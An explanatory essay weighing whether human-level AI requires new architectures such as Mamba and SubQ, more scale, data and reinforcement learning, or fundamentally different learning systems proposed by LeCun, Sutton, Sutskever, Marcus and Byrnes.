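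Zuzanna Stamirowska, chief executive and co-founder of the start-up Pathway, is more critical of the Transformer. In an interview, *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), she called it ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience. Pathway's own architecture, Dragon Hatchling, strengthens or weakens the connections between its artificial neurons as people use it. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *The post-transformer era has an answer to AI’s energy crisis*, she promised that such designs, which her company sells, would cut the cost of running models by a factor of ten or more. She gave no measurement to support the figure.

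Jerry Tworek and Rohan Anil are also building a company, Core Automation. Tworek previously worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Anil helped lead the initial training of Google's Gemini models. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reported their views in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). In 2024 Tworek thought that reinforcement learning might produce AGI in 2025. He now thinks that it improved test scores more than reliability in real work, and that models can't keep learning once people are using them. He argues that a new architecture is necessary, but this gives reason to expect human-level AI soon only if someone finds that architecture quickly.

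The best case for this view combines these positions. Current models already do a great deal of mental work, and some of their shortcomings are specific. Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, and the models don't retain what they learn while in use. If architecture causes these problems, a new architecture could remove them without much larger models. Meanwhile, compute keeps growing, and AI systems have begun to look for better designs themselves. On this view, Mamba's 2.2 points matter mainly as a sign that full attention can be improved on.

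### Cheaper reasoning

Anil regards written-out reasoning as a workaround for networks having too few layers, usually between a few dozen and about a hundred. As long as models rely on it, generating text faster lets them do more reasoning in the same time. Mamba-3 was almost seven times as fast as a Transformer at 16,384 tokens, so on the same chip it could make almost seven attempts at a problem in the time a Transformer takes to make one.

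If one attempt at a programming task succeeds 20 percent of the time, attempts are independent, and an automatic test recognizes a correct program, the chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79 percent. An architecture that generates text with less compute makes more attempts practical. This also helps with training, because reinforcement learning requires the model to produce many attempts and compare them.

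The calculation assumes that the model can sometimes do the task. If it can't, seven attempts are no better than one. Attempts by the same model also tend to share the same mistakes, so they aren't independent. And much human work, such as judging whether a business plan is sound, has no automatic test. An optimist can reply that code and mathematical proofs can be tested automatically, and that some definitions of AGI, including the Forecasting Research Institute's, include cost.

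Some of the saving has already reached customers. Most layers in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super are Mamba-2 layers, and outside companies offer the model for about $0.30 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens, according to *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*, a newsletter issue from DeepLearning.AI. The price does not come only from Mamba, since the model also uses only part of its network for each token and predicts several tokens at once, and a Transformer can do both.

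### Subquadratic's claims

The Miami start-up Subquadratic made a bolder claim about cost when it launched its SubQ model in May 2026. eWeek's *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks* repeated the company's description of SubQ as the first commercial language model with a fully subquadratic architecture, able to process 12 million tokens at about a fifth of the cost of frontier models. SubQ uses sparse attention, which compares the current token with only some of the earlier ones. Choosing which ones is the hard part. DeepSeek's version first scores every earlier token, and although each score takes little compute, the total scoring work still grows quadratically with the length of the text. Subquadratic says it has avoided this, but the business technology site Verdict described the claim as unverified.

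Alex Whedon, the company's chief technology officer, argued that hybrids give only "a scalar benefit" while SubQ has a scaling-law advantage, according to an article that SoylentNews reposted. The company's figures show a speed-up of 7.2 times at 128,000 tokens and 52.2 times at a million, so the speed advantage grows almost in proportion to text length. But reading long texts faster does not show that SubQ learns more from the same training compute, which is what a better scaling law would mean.

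In June the data firm Appen confirmed part of the efficiency claim in tests that Subquadratic had commissioned, as Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026) disclose in *Technical Benchmark Brief*. Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* reports that at a million tokens, Appen found SubQ's attention code to be 56 times as fast as FlashAttention-2, a standard implementation of full attention. That figure covers only the attention operation, and the whole model speeds up by less. Accounts differ on whether Appen tested the 12-million-token claim. Verdict reports that Appen found near-perfect retrieval at that length, but Clubic reports that it tested only up to 2 million tokens.

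The company later weakened its claim about how it had made the model. At launch, its chief executive, Justin Dangel, said that the team had rebuilt attention from first principles. The technical report then said that the team had taken an existing open-weight model, replaced its attention and trained it on about a trillion more tokens. The next release, which Dotson (2026) covered on 2 December in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, had a limit of 4 million tokens, a third of the figure from May. Subquadratic's product page, *SubQ Savant*, listed a price of $0.10 per million input tokens.

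Processing long inputs with less computation is useful, and Subquadratic's ability to add its method to a finished model suggests that others could adopt such methods quickly. But it also means that owners of existing Transformers can make them more efficient without switching to a new family of models. *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (Subquadratic, 2026) says that the model "retained" strong performance on knowledge and coding tests, but does not claim that more efficient attention made it better at them.

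### Learning during use

Tworek describes two ways a model can adapt after its release. The user can put new information into the context, which is flexible, but the information disappears when the conversation ends or the software shortens the text. Developers can also continue training the parameters, but this takes a lot of data and may damage what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A state that persists between conversations might offer something in between, since its size and the computation needed to run it would stay the same for years.

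The idea is more than an analogy, because some designs with a fixed state already learn inside it in a limited sense. DeltaNet, the linear attention model from which Gated DeltaNet descends, updates its state by the delta rule. For a single output number it is:

s_new = s + β·(v − s·k)·k

Here s is the state, k is the key of the current token, v is the value to store under that key, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The product s·k is the value the state currently returns for the key, so the term in brackets is the error in that prediction. The update is one step of gradient descent, the method used to train a network's parameters, but it happens as the model processes its input.

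In the earlier example of interference, the state holds 4 under the key (1, 0), and the model now stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The state already returns 2.4 for the new key, so with β = 1 the rule adds only the missing 7.6 times the key, and the state becomes (8.56, 6.08). It now returns exactly 10 for the new key, where plain addition would have given 12.4. But it returns 8.56 instead of 4 for the old key, which is a small example of catastrophic forgetting, where learning a new item damages an old one.

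A persistent state therefore moves the problem of forgetting to a new place without solving it. Storing facts is also different from acquiring a skill. An assistant that remembers every correction a lawyer made to its contracts may still not draft the next one better. Tworek proposes building the method of learning into the architecture, so that the model determines which experiences to keep and which old knowledge to protect. He and Anil think such a design could retain parts of the Transformer. Success would provide the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which would matter far more than a few points on standard benchmarks. But according to 机器之心, researchers have worked on the problem for a long time without finding a simple and reliable method.

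### Gains that multiply

A compute-equivalent gain multiplies whatever compute a developer has. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, reaching 64 times its original level after three years. If new architectures also contribute a compute-equivalent gain of 2 each year, the developer has the equivalent of 512 times the original compute. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found for small Transformers, the removable part of the loss falls by about 44 percent, compared with 32 percent from the growth in compute alone.

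This assumes that each gain is independent of the ones before it, but two improvements often fix the same weakness. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide one test of this in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, which describes ASI-Arch, an automated search for better versions of DeltaNet. They had the system turn its best results into general design rules and apply them to three other architectures with 340 million parameters. The average score of GLA, a relatively simple design, rose by 2.05 points, while Mamba-2 gained 0.35 and HGRN2, another recurrent design, gained 0.14. Xu and colleagues suggest that Mamba-2 and HGRN2 already had mechanisms that did part of the same job.

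Optimists can answer that the large gains come instead from a better scaling exponent, which makes an architecture's lead grow with model size. Altman is in effect betting on such a gain when he makes the comparison with LSTMs. Mamba-3 has shown no sign of one so far, since its lead over the Transformer did not grow with size.

### Machines that search for architectures

ASI-Arch had language models propose a change to DeltaNet, write the code, train the network, analyze the result and use it for the next proposal. Older automated methods chose from parts that people had written. The team published the work in July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. The title refers to the Go program that beat a world champion with moves that surprised experts. In the original abstract, the team announced artificial superintelligence for AI research and a scaling law for scientific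 discovery. The current version has a plainer title, and its abstract omits both claims.

The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks. The team retrained about 150 with 340 million parameters, counted 105 of them as state of the art, and trained five with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The best of the five averaged 52.01 percent over 14 tests, 0.97 points above DeltaNet. Mamba-2 averaged 51.38 percent, 0.34 points above DeltaNet. The team's headline claim of nearly three times Mamba-2's gain compares these two margins.

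Even that lead somewhat overstates the improvement. The winner beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the eight tests that had guided the search, but by only 0.25 on six new tests. The five finalists also trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet and used considerably more memory. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so a comparison at equal training time would have been less favourable to the finalists.

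Some readers suspected that the winners were just the luckiest of 1,773 noisy results. Retraining at larger sizes answers much of this worry, though choosing the best of five finalists leaves a little room for luck. A forum post, *ASI-ARCH does this hold up*, objected that each design's score depended partly on a language model's opinion, so a persuasive description might raise the score. The post also argued that the "law" was a straight line on one graph, and that the winning designs were stacks of familiar parts. The forum's moderators marked the post as low quality, but its points are easy to check. The line shows the number of designs that passed a fixed threshold, which can keep rising even if the best design stops improving. When Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where the ideas in the 105 successful designs came from, it attributed 48.6 percent to human papers, 44.8 percent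 to the system's own experiments and 6.6 percent to original invention.

A follow-up, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), extended the approach to training data and training algorithms. Newer models have also made the search more efficient. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds and had them improve Gated DeltaNet-2. They trained only 63 candidates, at 150 million parameters, and used fewer training tokens for designs that needed more compute per token, so that total compute was equal. At 1.3 billion parameters, the winner averaged 54.5 percent on common-sense tests, against 52.7 for Gated DeltaNet-2 and 53.9 for the best rival. But its lead over Gated DeltaNet-2 in finding planted facts shrank from 4 points in the small models to 0.4 in the larger ones.

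Liu and colleagues also ran a search that scored designs only on text prediction. The resulting design predicted one of the two test texts much better, but it did worse on the other and on tests of common sense and retrieval. Agents improve what the score measures, and nobody has a quick way to score how close a design is to human-level AI.

Small-scale screening could also miss a gain like the Transformer's, because ASI-Arch would have discarded any design whose advantage appears only in larger models. To find such a design, the agents would have to train each candidate at several sizes and compare how fast the losses fall as model size increases. This would take far more compute. One of ASI-Arch's runs at 1.3 billion parameters used roughly a thousand times as much compute as a run at 20 million. More capable agents might need fewer runs because they could better predict which candidates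 are worth testing at larger sizes, and this is the kind of help that Altman expects from them.

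## The view that scale, data and training matter more than architecture

Many people who expect human-level AI soon base that view on developers continuing to add training compute, improve training data and use more reinforcement learning, rather than on Mamba. They think the Transformer is already good enough, and that human-level AI may arrive within a few years whichever architecture the laboratories use.

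The warnings of late 2026 fit this pattern. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI systems would improve their successors faster and faster. According to the magazine, the most influential new evidence is a report on how fast Anthropic's models are improving, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The report does not announce a new architecture. Most people with these worries still expect the extreme dangers to be a few years away.

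### From the bitter lesson to GPT-3

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the preference for scale. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that general methods that can use more computation eventually work best. Computing power seems fixed during a typical project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what experts know. That improvement eventually stops, while computing gets cheaper and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes the program. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

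Sutton argued against writing human knowledge into programs, and Mamba has no rules of grammar or facts about the world written into it. His essay therefore doesn't imply that architecture is unimportant. It suggests judging any new design by whether it keeps improving as compute grows.

OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, was more than ten times as large as any earlier neural network. Gwern writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that most observers, himself included, were surprised that so large an increase did not bring diminishing returns. The hypothesis is that neural networks with more data and compute generalize better and acquire new abilities, even ones nobody designed. GPT-3 was unusually good evidence for this because its architecture had hardly changed from GPT-2's. Developers have since changed size, data and training methods together, which makes it much harder to tell how much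 each contributed.

### Data and model changes compared

An essay from the research institute Epoch AI describes a puzzle about software progress, which means reaching the same ability with less training compute through better algorithms or data. The essay's best guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the best guess implies that DeepSeek-V3 used training compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2. Yet both are Transformers, and the differences between them look too modest to explain such a large gain.

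Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His example is Qwen3, a Chinese model whose architecture and training set-up he calls practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to a larger dataset that more closely matches the skills people test. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. He presents little detailed evidence, but he proposes testing the claim by training old and new architectures on both old and new data, with the same amount of compute.

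Researchers published a version of that experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose an open model recipe and a public text collection. A recipe includes the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and other training settings as well as the architecture. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ran from OpenWebText, which holds pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to select text that improves a model's performance.

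The researchers trained combinations of old and new at compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and at each budget they searched for the best balance between model size and amount of text. They scored each model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because they could not fairly compare the losses of models trained on different text. The table shows the compute-equivalent gains at the largest budget.

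| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Data only | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

Better data had the same effect as about 3.6 doublings of compute, and better recipes about 1.9. Compounding the yearly gain of 1.57 over six years gives a total saving of about 15-fold. This is much smaller than the 44-fold saving from multiplying 3.7 for recipes by 12.0 for data, so the two savings overlap. The researchers nevertheless call the gains mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. These statements can both be true, because a model with modern data reaches the old score with very little compute, and a modern recipe may help less when so little compute is used.

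The experiment supports Millidge's claim for small models, but its scale and choice of benchmarks limit how far the result extends. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with roughly 30,000 times as much compute as the largest training run in the experiment. Small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training data matters a great deal, while a large model can learn from mediocre text without losing much. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it many times over. What counts as better data also depends partly on how closely it resembles the test. The Pile, a collection that includes research papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES mostly tests ordinary English prose. A coding test might have reversed that result.

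The researchers also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They think its main value was making large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory, or become too slow to finish. A change that prevents these failures may save no compute in a small model.

All the recipes are Transformers, so the experiment does not test Mamba, and the gain of 3.7 measures only refinements to the Transformer. The set-up would also have missed most of what Mamba offers, including generating long texts with less computation, because it counted only training compute and limited every model to 2,048 tokens at a time. The experiment does show that over six years, in small models, developers gained more from changing the training data than from refining the Transformer.

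### Compute and reinforcement learning

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers used more and better chips and trained models for longer. At that growth rate, compute doubles roughly every five months, so an architecture that halved the compute needed to reach a given loss would bring the same gain as about five months of growth in compute.

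However, more compute for learning to predict text does not explain all the recent progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) attributed most of the previous two years' gains to better methods. It estimated that a new model with only GPT-4's training compute would not have been much worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's best models. GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 had used far more compute for text prediction but improved less than one might have expected.

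Reinforcement learning had become more productive, especially on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in its predecessor, o1. Redwood Research attributed most of o3's improvement over o1 to reinforcement learning, since the underlying language models probably differed little. If so, a large gain in ability required no new architecture.

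### The frontier since 2024

The speed-up is visible in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, while non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. But heavier reinforcement learning arrived within months of the use of more compute to answer each question, so we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed. An unannounced change of architecture could also have contributed.

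A single overall score also doesn't show differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts GPT-6 Astra first overall in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

METR uses a more concrete measure, the 50 percent time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its horizon is two hours, however long the model takes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, or an eightfold rise each year.

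A tenfold increase on this scale can be much harder at one point than at another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's chart can show a straight line even when tenfold increases differ in difficulty.

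METR also began to run out of long tasks, and in May 2026 warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but that models did worse where judgment mattered. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

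Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that tasks with automatic marking are tidier than real work. He relies on figures from inside the laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a horizon of a few hours, far below the 16 hours at which METR's older tests became unreliable. But the figures had been 23 and 13 percent in March, so both at least doubled in seven months. Naam's evidence casts more doubt on how capable the systems already are than on whether they are improving quickly.

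A METR report on Anthropic complicates the case for scale. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that, since October 2025, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. It also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

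The public record doesn't show whether the AI-assisted researchers were improving data, reinforcement learning or architecture. METR examined records of algorithmic and data efficiency, according to a list from its report that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An outsider can't use the report to show that architecture contributed little.

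### Scaling needed an architecture that scales

Defenders of architecture can point out that all this compute would have achieved much less in an older network. Epoch AI's essay cites the study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. Without a design that made such good use of extra compute, progress since 2017 might not have seemed to come mainly from scale.

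Those who emphasize scale can accept that the Transformer may have been necessary for today's models without concluding that the next ones need another new architecture. Their view would be weaker if a new design improved faster with compute than the Transformer does, because the choice of architecture would then determine how much further scaling could go. Mamba-3 has not yet provided that evidence, since its lead did not grow with model size.

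### Whether compute can keep growing

Fivefold annual growth in training compute is faster than the growth in chip production. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than that only while developers keep lengthening training runs or the leading laboratories keep taking a larger share of the world's chips.

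Laboratories cannot indefinitely lengthen their training runs or increase their share of the chip supply. Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. The leading laboratories can increase their share of chips for longer, since they still use well under the whole supply, but Epoch AI thinks this may also end within a few years. If training compute then grew only as fast as chip sales do now, it would rise about 16-fold in three years instead of 125-fold.

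A slowdown of this kind would weaken the simplest version of the argument from scale, but AI progress need not stop. Redwood Research expected slower compute growth to slow AI progress only after a lag of perhaps two or three years. Better data, training methods and architectures could also make up for part of the lost growth in compute. Architectural progress like Mamba's would matter more if compute grew more slowly. If compute doubled every nine months instead of every five, a design that halved the compute requirement would be worth nine months of growth instead of five.

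### Whether data will run out

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. Developers may need more text or practice tasks of a kind they already have. They may need better examples of a skill, such as expert solutions to hard problems. Or they may have no data on a skill, such as operating a particular factory machine. Forethought accepts that the first two shortages already reduce the benefit of training larger models on text. It also thinks a lack of examples of good research judgment could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

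Its main reply is that developers can make data as well as collect it. It is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve the problem, so reinforcement learning can produce solutions better than any that people have written down. Improvement becomes harder once the data is better than the best human work, because there are no better experts to copy. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it.

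Today's models work well with the Transformer because they were trained on vast numbers of articles, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. If AI systems invented a replacement, they would at first be worse at doing research on it, because no such material would exist.

For ordinary jobs, Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their work for four months, which would capture about 300 years of experience. That might be plenty for a system that learns as efficiently as a person, but current models need far more examples than people do. Forethought expects automated researchers to discover a more efficient way of learning first, perhaps with a new paradigm. Its answer to the data objection therefore depends on a gain in learning efficiency that more compute and better data have not yet produced.

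Beren Millidge draws a less optimistic conclusion from the same dependence on data. Laboratories pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write out examples of their reasoning, and they build detailed copies of websites and computer systems for models to practise in. He compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, whose programmers tried to capture specialists' knowledge in code. It also resembles the reliance on human knowledge that Sutton warned against. Millidge suspects that an AI that needs so much prepared instruction still lacks the core ability to learn that human-level AI would require, so he now expects human-level AI somewhat later.

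## The view that human-level AI needs a different kind of learning system

A third view starts from Millidge's suspicion that today's models lack the core ability to learn. People who hold this view give Mamba's gains very little weight, because Mamba will usually lack whatever next-token training can't teach a Transformer.

Under the scaling law, even the best architecture could only reduce the loss to E, the loss of a perfect predictor. A perfect predictor of human writing would finish a lawyer's letter as the lawyer would have, but it might still be unable to learn an unfamiliar job by doing it for a few weeks. The researchers who hold this view disagree about what is missing, how to supply it and how suddenly it might arrive.

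### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that can be used to predict the results of an action. Before he left Meta, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," as quoted in the publication Transformer. He proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which, despite its name, is mainly a different training task.

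A JEPA model predicts a compressed description, which can leave out details nobody could foresee, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, and keep the path of a moving ball. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied this to video, with LeCun as a co-author. They hide patches of a clip and train two networks together. The encoder, E, turns the visible patches, x, into lists of numbers. The predictor, P, uses these to guess the lists for the hidden patches, whose positions it gets from a marker, Δ. Training minimizes

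‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Here y is the complete clip, and Ē is a second copy of the encoder, which produces the right answers. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the predictor outputs (0.9, 2.3) and the right answer is (1.0, 2.0), the loss is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

An encoder that described every video as (0, 0) would make the loss zero without capturing anything about the videos, a failure researchers call collapse. The stop-gradient, sg, prevents training from adjusting Ē to make its outputs easier to predict, and the parameters of Ē slowly follow a running average of those of E. Next-token prediction doesn't have this problem because the right answer is a word that somebody wrote.

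Assran and colleagues trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how the arm's movement would change the description of the next frame. To plan, the system predicts the result of each possible movement it considers and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the description of a goal image. It makes that movement, then repeats the process with a new camera image.

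Robot arms in two laboratories used this method to pick up and place objects, with no training on the task and no data collected in those laboratories. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 percent with unfamiliar objects. However, people supplied images of the intermediate goals, so the system worked out how to move the arm but not which steps the task required.

Mamba's developers changed the architecture and kept the training task. LeCun's group kept the Transformer for V-JEPA 2's encoder and both its predictors but changed the training task, and the model gained a robot skill that better text prediction would not obviously have produced. This supports the claim that the training task matters, but it doesn't show that scale has stopped mattering. More video, a larger model, longer training, and longer, higher-resolution clips each improved V-JEPA 2, and together they raised its average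 on six recognition tests by 4 points. V-JEPA 2 also needed more data than a child does, since its million hours of video equal about 170 years of waking life.

LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, wants world models that also cover abstract causes and effects, so that a system could break a goal, such as entering a new market, into steps. According to the publication Transformer, simulating actions before taking them has so far worked only for fairly short, specific tasks.

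### Silver and Sutton's learning from experience

LeCun's learner gains most of its knowledge by watching. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton think knowledge should come mainly from acting. Their 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, proposed agents that learn over months or years from the measurable results of their actions. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated roughly 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

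Sutton's complaint about language models follows from his "bitter lesson". These models use enormous amounts of computation, as he recommended, but they learn from human text, which is finite and second-hand. In his view, they are partly another attempt to build in what people already know.

The mechanism is reinforcement learning with a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. After each step, the learner computes an error:

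δ = r + γ·V(next) − V(now)

V is the estimated value of a situation, r is any reward just received, and γ, which is at most 1, discounts future rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.6, makes a move, loses a piece and lowers its estimate to 0.3. With no reward yet and γ = 1, δ is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and the program can learn that the move was bad without finishing the game. The publication Transformer reports that Sutton and Andrew Barto described this kind of learning in the 1980s, years before anyone realized that the brain's dopamine system uses it.

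LeCun gave reinforcement learning a much smaller role. In 2016 he compared learning to a cake, with prediction as the cake itself, learning from labelled examples as the icing, and reinforcement as the cherry on top. The RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* points out that language-model training now follows this pattern, although reinforcement may take more than a small share of the computation in models built to act as agents.

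Recent training methods complicate the charge that language models merely imitate. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks the major new training stage of 2025 and wrote that models developed reasoning-like strategies from it. Developers have already adopted part of what Silver and Sutton want. They have mostly not adopted the other part, in which a system keeps learning after release and learns from consequences that no program was written in advance to check.

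### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 podcast interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first.

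He used this to explain why models do so well on tests but are less useful in practice than their scores suggest. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. Developers choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and he suspects that they take inspiration from the tests they want their models to do well on. If the resulting skill transfers poorly to other tasks, test scores rise faster than the models' usefulness.

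Evolution may have prepared people to see and walk, but it can't have prepared them specifically for mathematics or programming. Since people learn those quickly and reliably too, Sutskever infers that they have a better way of learning. He wants to build something like a very bright 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn any job.

His account of the mechanism is the least detailed of the five. He expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he also said that anything they achieve can be done without them, only more slowly. He has ideas about the deeper principle but declined to discuss them, so outsiders can't judge whether they would work. He did say that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do.

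### Marcus's symbols

Gary Marcus thinks neural networks are poor at applying a rule to cases unlike those in their training data. In a demonstration from the 1990s, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it typically answered 1110, because it had never needed to output a 1 in the last place. A program with the rule "output = x" gets every case right because x can stand for any number. Marcus therefore proposes neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit variables, rules and stored facts.

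Part of his objection concerns architecture, and a new architecture could in principle answer that part. In a very small example of this, Mamba-3 scored perfectly on parity with strings longer than any it was trained on. But that result depended on rotations its designers had added, and nobody has a comparable technique for legal or scientific reasoning.

Language models also now write and run computer programs, which gives them a symbolic component outside the network. In 2025 Marcus claimed this as a vindication. His claim is fair as a point about design, but the use of such tools weakens any forecast that language models will stall, because developers can add them without abandoning the models. In early 2026 Marcus also cited Meta's delay of a new model as one sign that insiders were losing faith in scaling, though a company can delay a model for many other reasons.

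### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects human-level AI to come from an algorithm like the brain's. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, describes the mechanism as actor-critic reinforcement learning. The actor chooses what to do or think, and the critic supplies a value function like the one above.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the brain's learning algorithm must have a fairly simple core, because the human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units and the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome. People invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. Language models, he argues, get most of their power from imitating text. Deaf children in Nicaragua invented a new sign language without having a language to copy, and he doubts that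 a language model trained on no grammatical text would do the same.

He hopes nobody finds the algorithm soon, because he thinks it would be extremely dangerous. Several critics doubt the premise. One reader replied that the core of a modern language model would also fit into a 30-page guide, yet it took years of research to get from that core to today's models.

### What language models have learned since

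Holders of this view have named particular abilities that they thought language models, or AI generally, would lack. Their record is mixed.

| Ability | Who named it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that an object moves with the table it stands on | LeCun, 2022 | Shown, at least in words |
| Keeping a very long answer free of fatal errors | LeCun, 2023 | Shown on many problems with checkable answers, less reliable elsewhere |
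| Turning published proofs into a form a computer can check | Marcus, 2022 | Shown for many proofs, not for every proof |
| Cooking competently in any kitchen | Marcus, 2022 | Not shown |
| Founding a company and bringing it to $1 billion a year without human help | Byrnes, 2025 | Not shown |
| Learning to drive from about 30 hours of practice after general experience | Byrnes, 2026 | Not shown |

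LeCun argued that if each token has a probability *e* of ruining the answer, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* = 0.001 and 10,000 tokens, that is about 1 in 22,000. Yet reasoning models solve hard problems with answers of that length. The formula holds only if no error can be repaired, and models have learned through reinforcement learning to check their work and start again. Similarly, his example of the table failed because he had underestimated how much a model can infer about the physical world from text.

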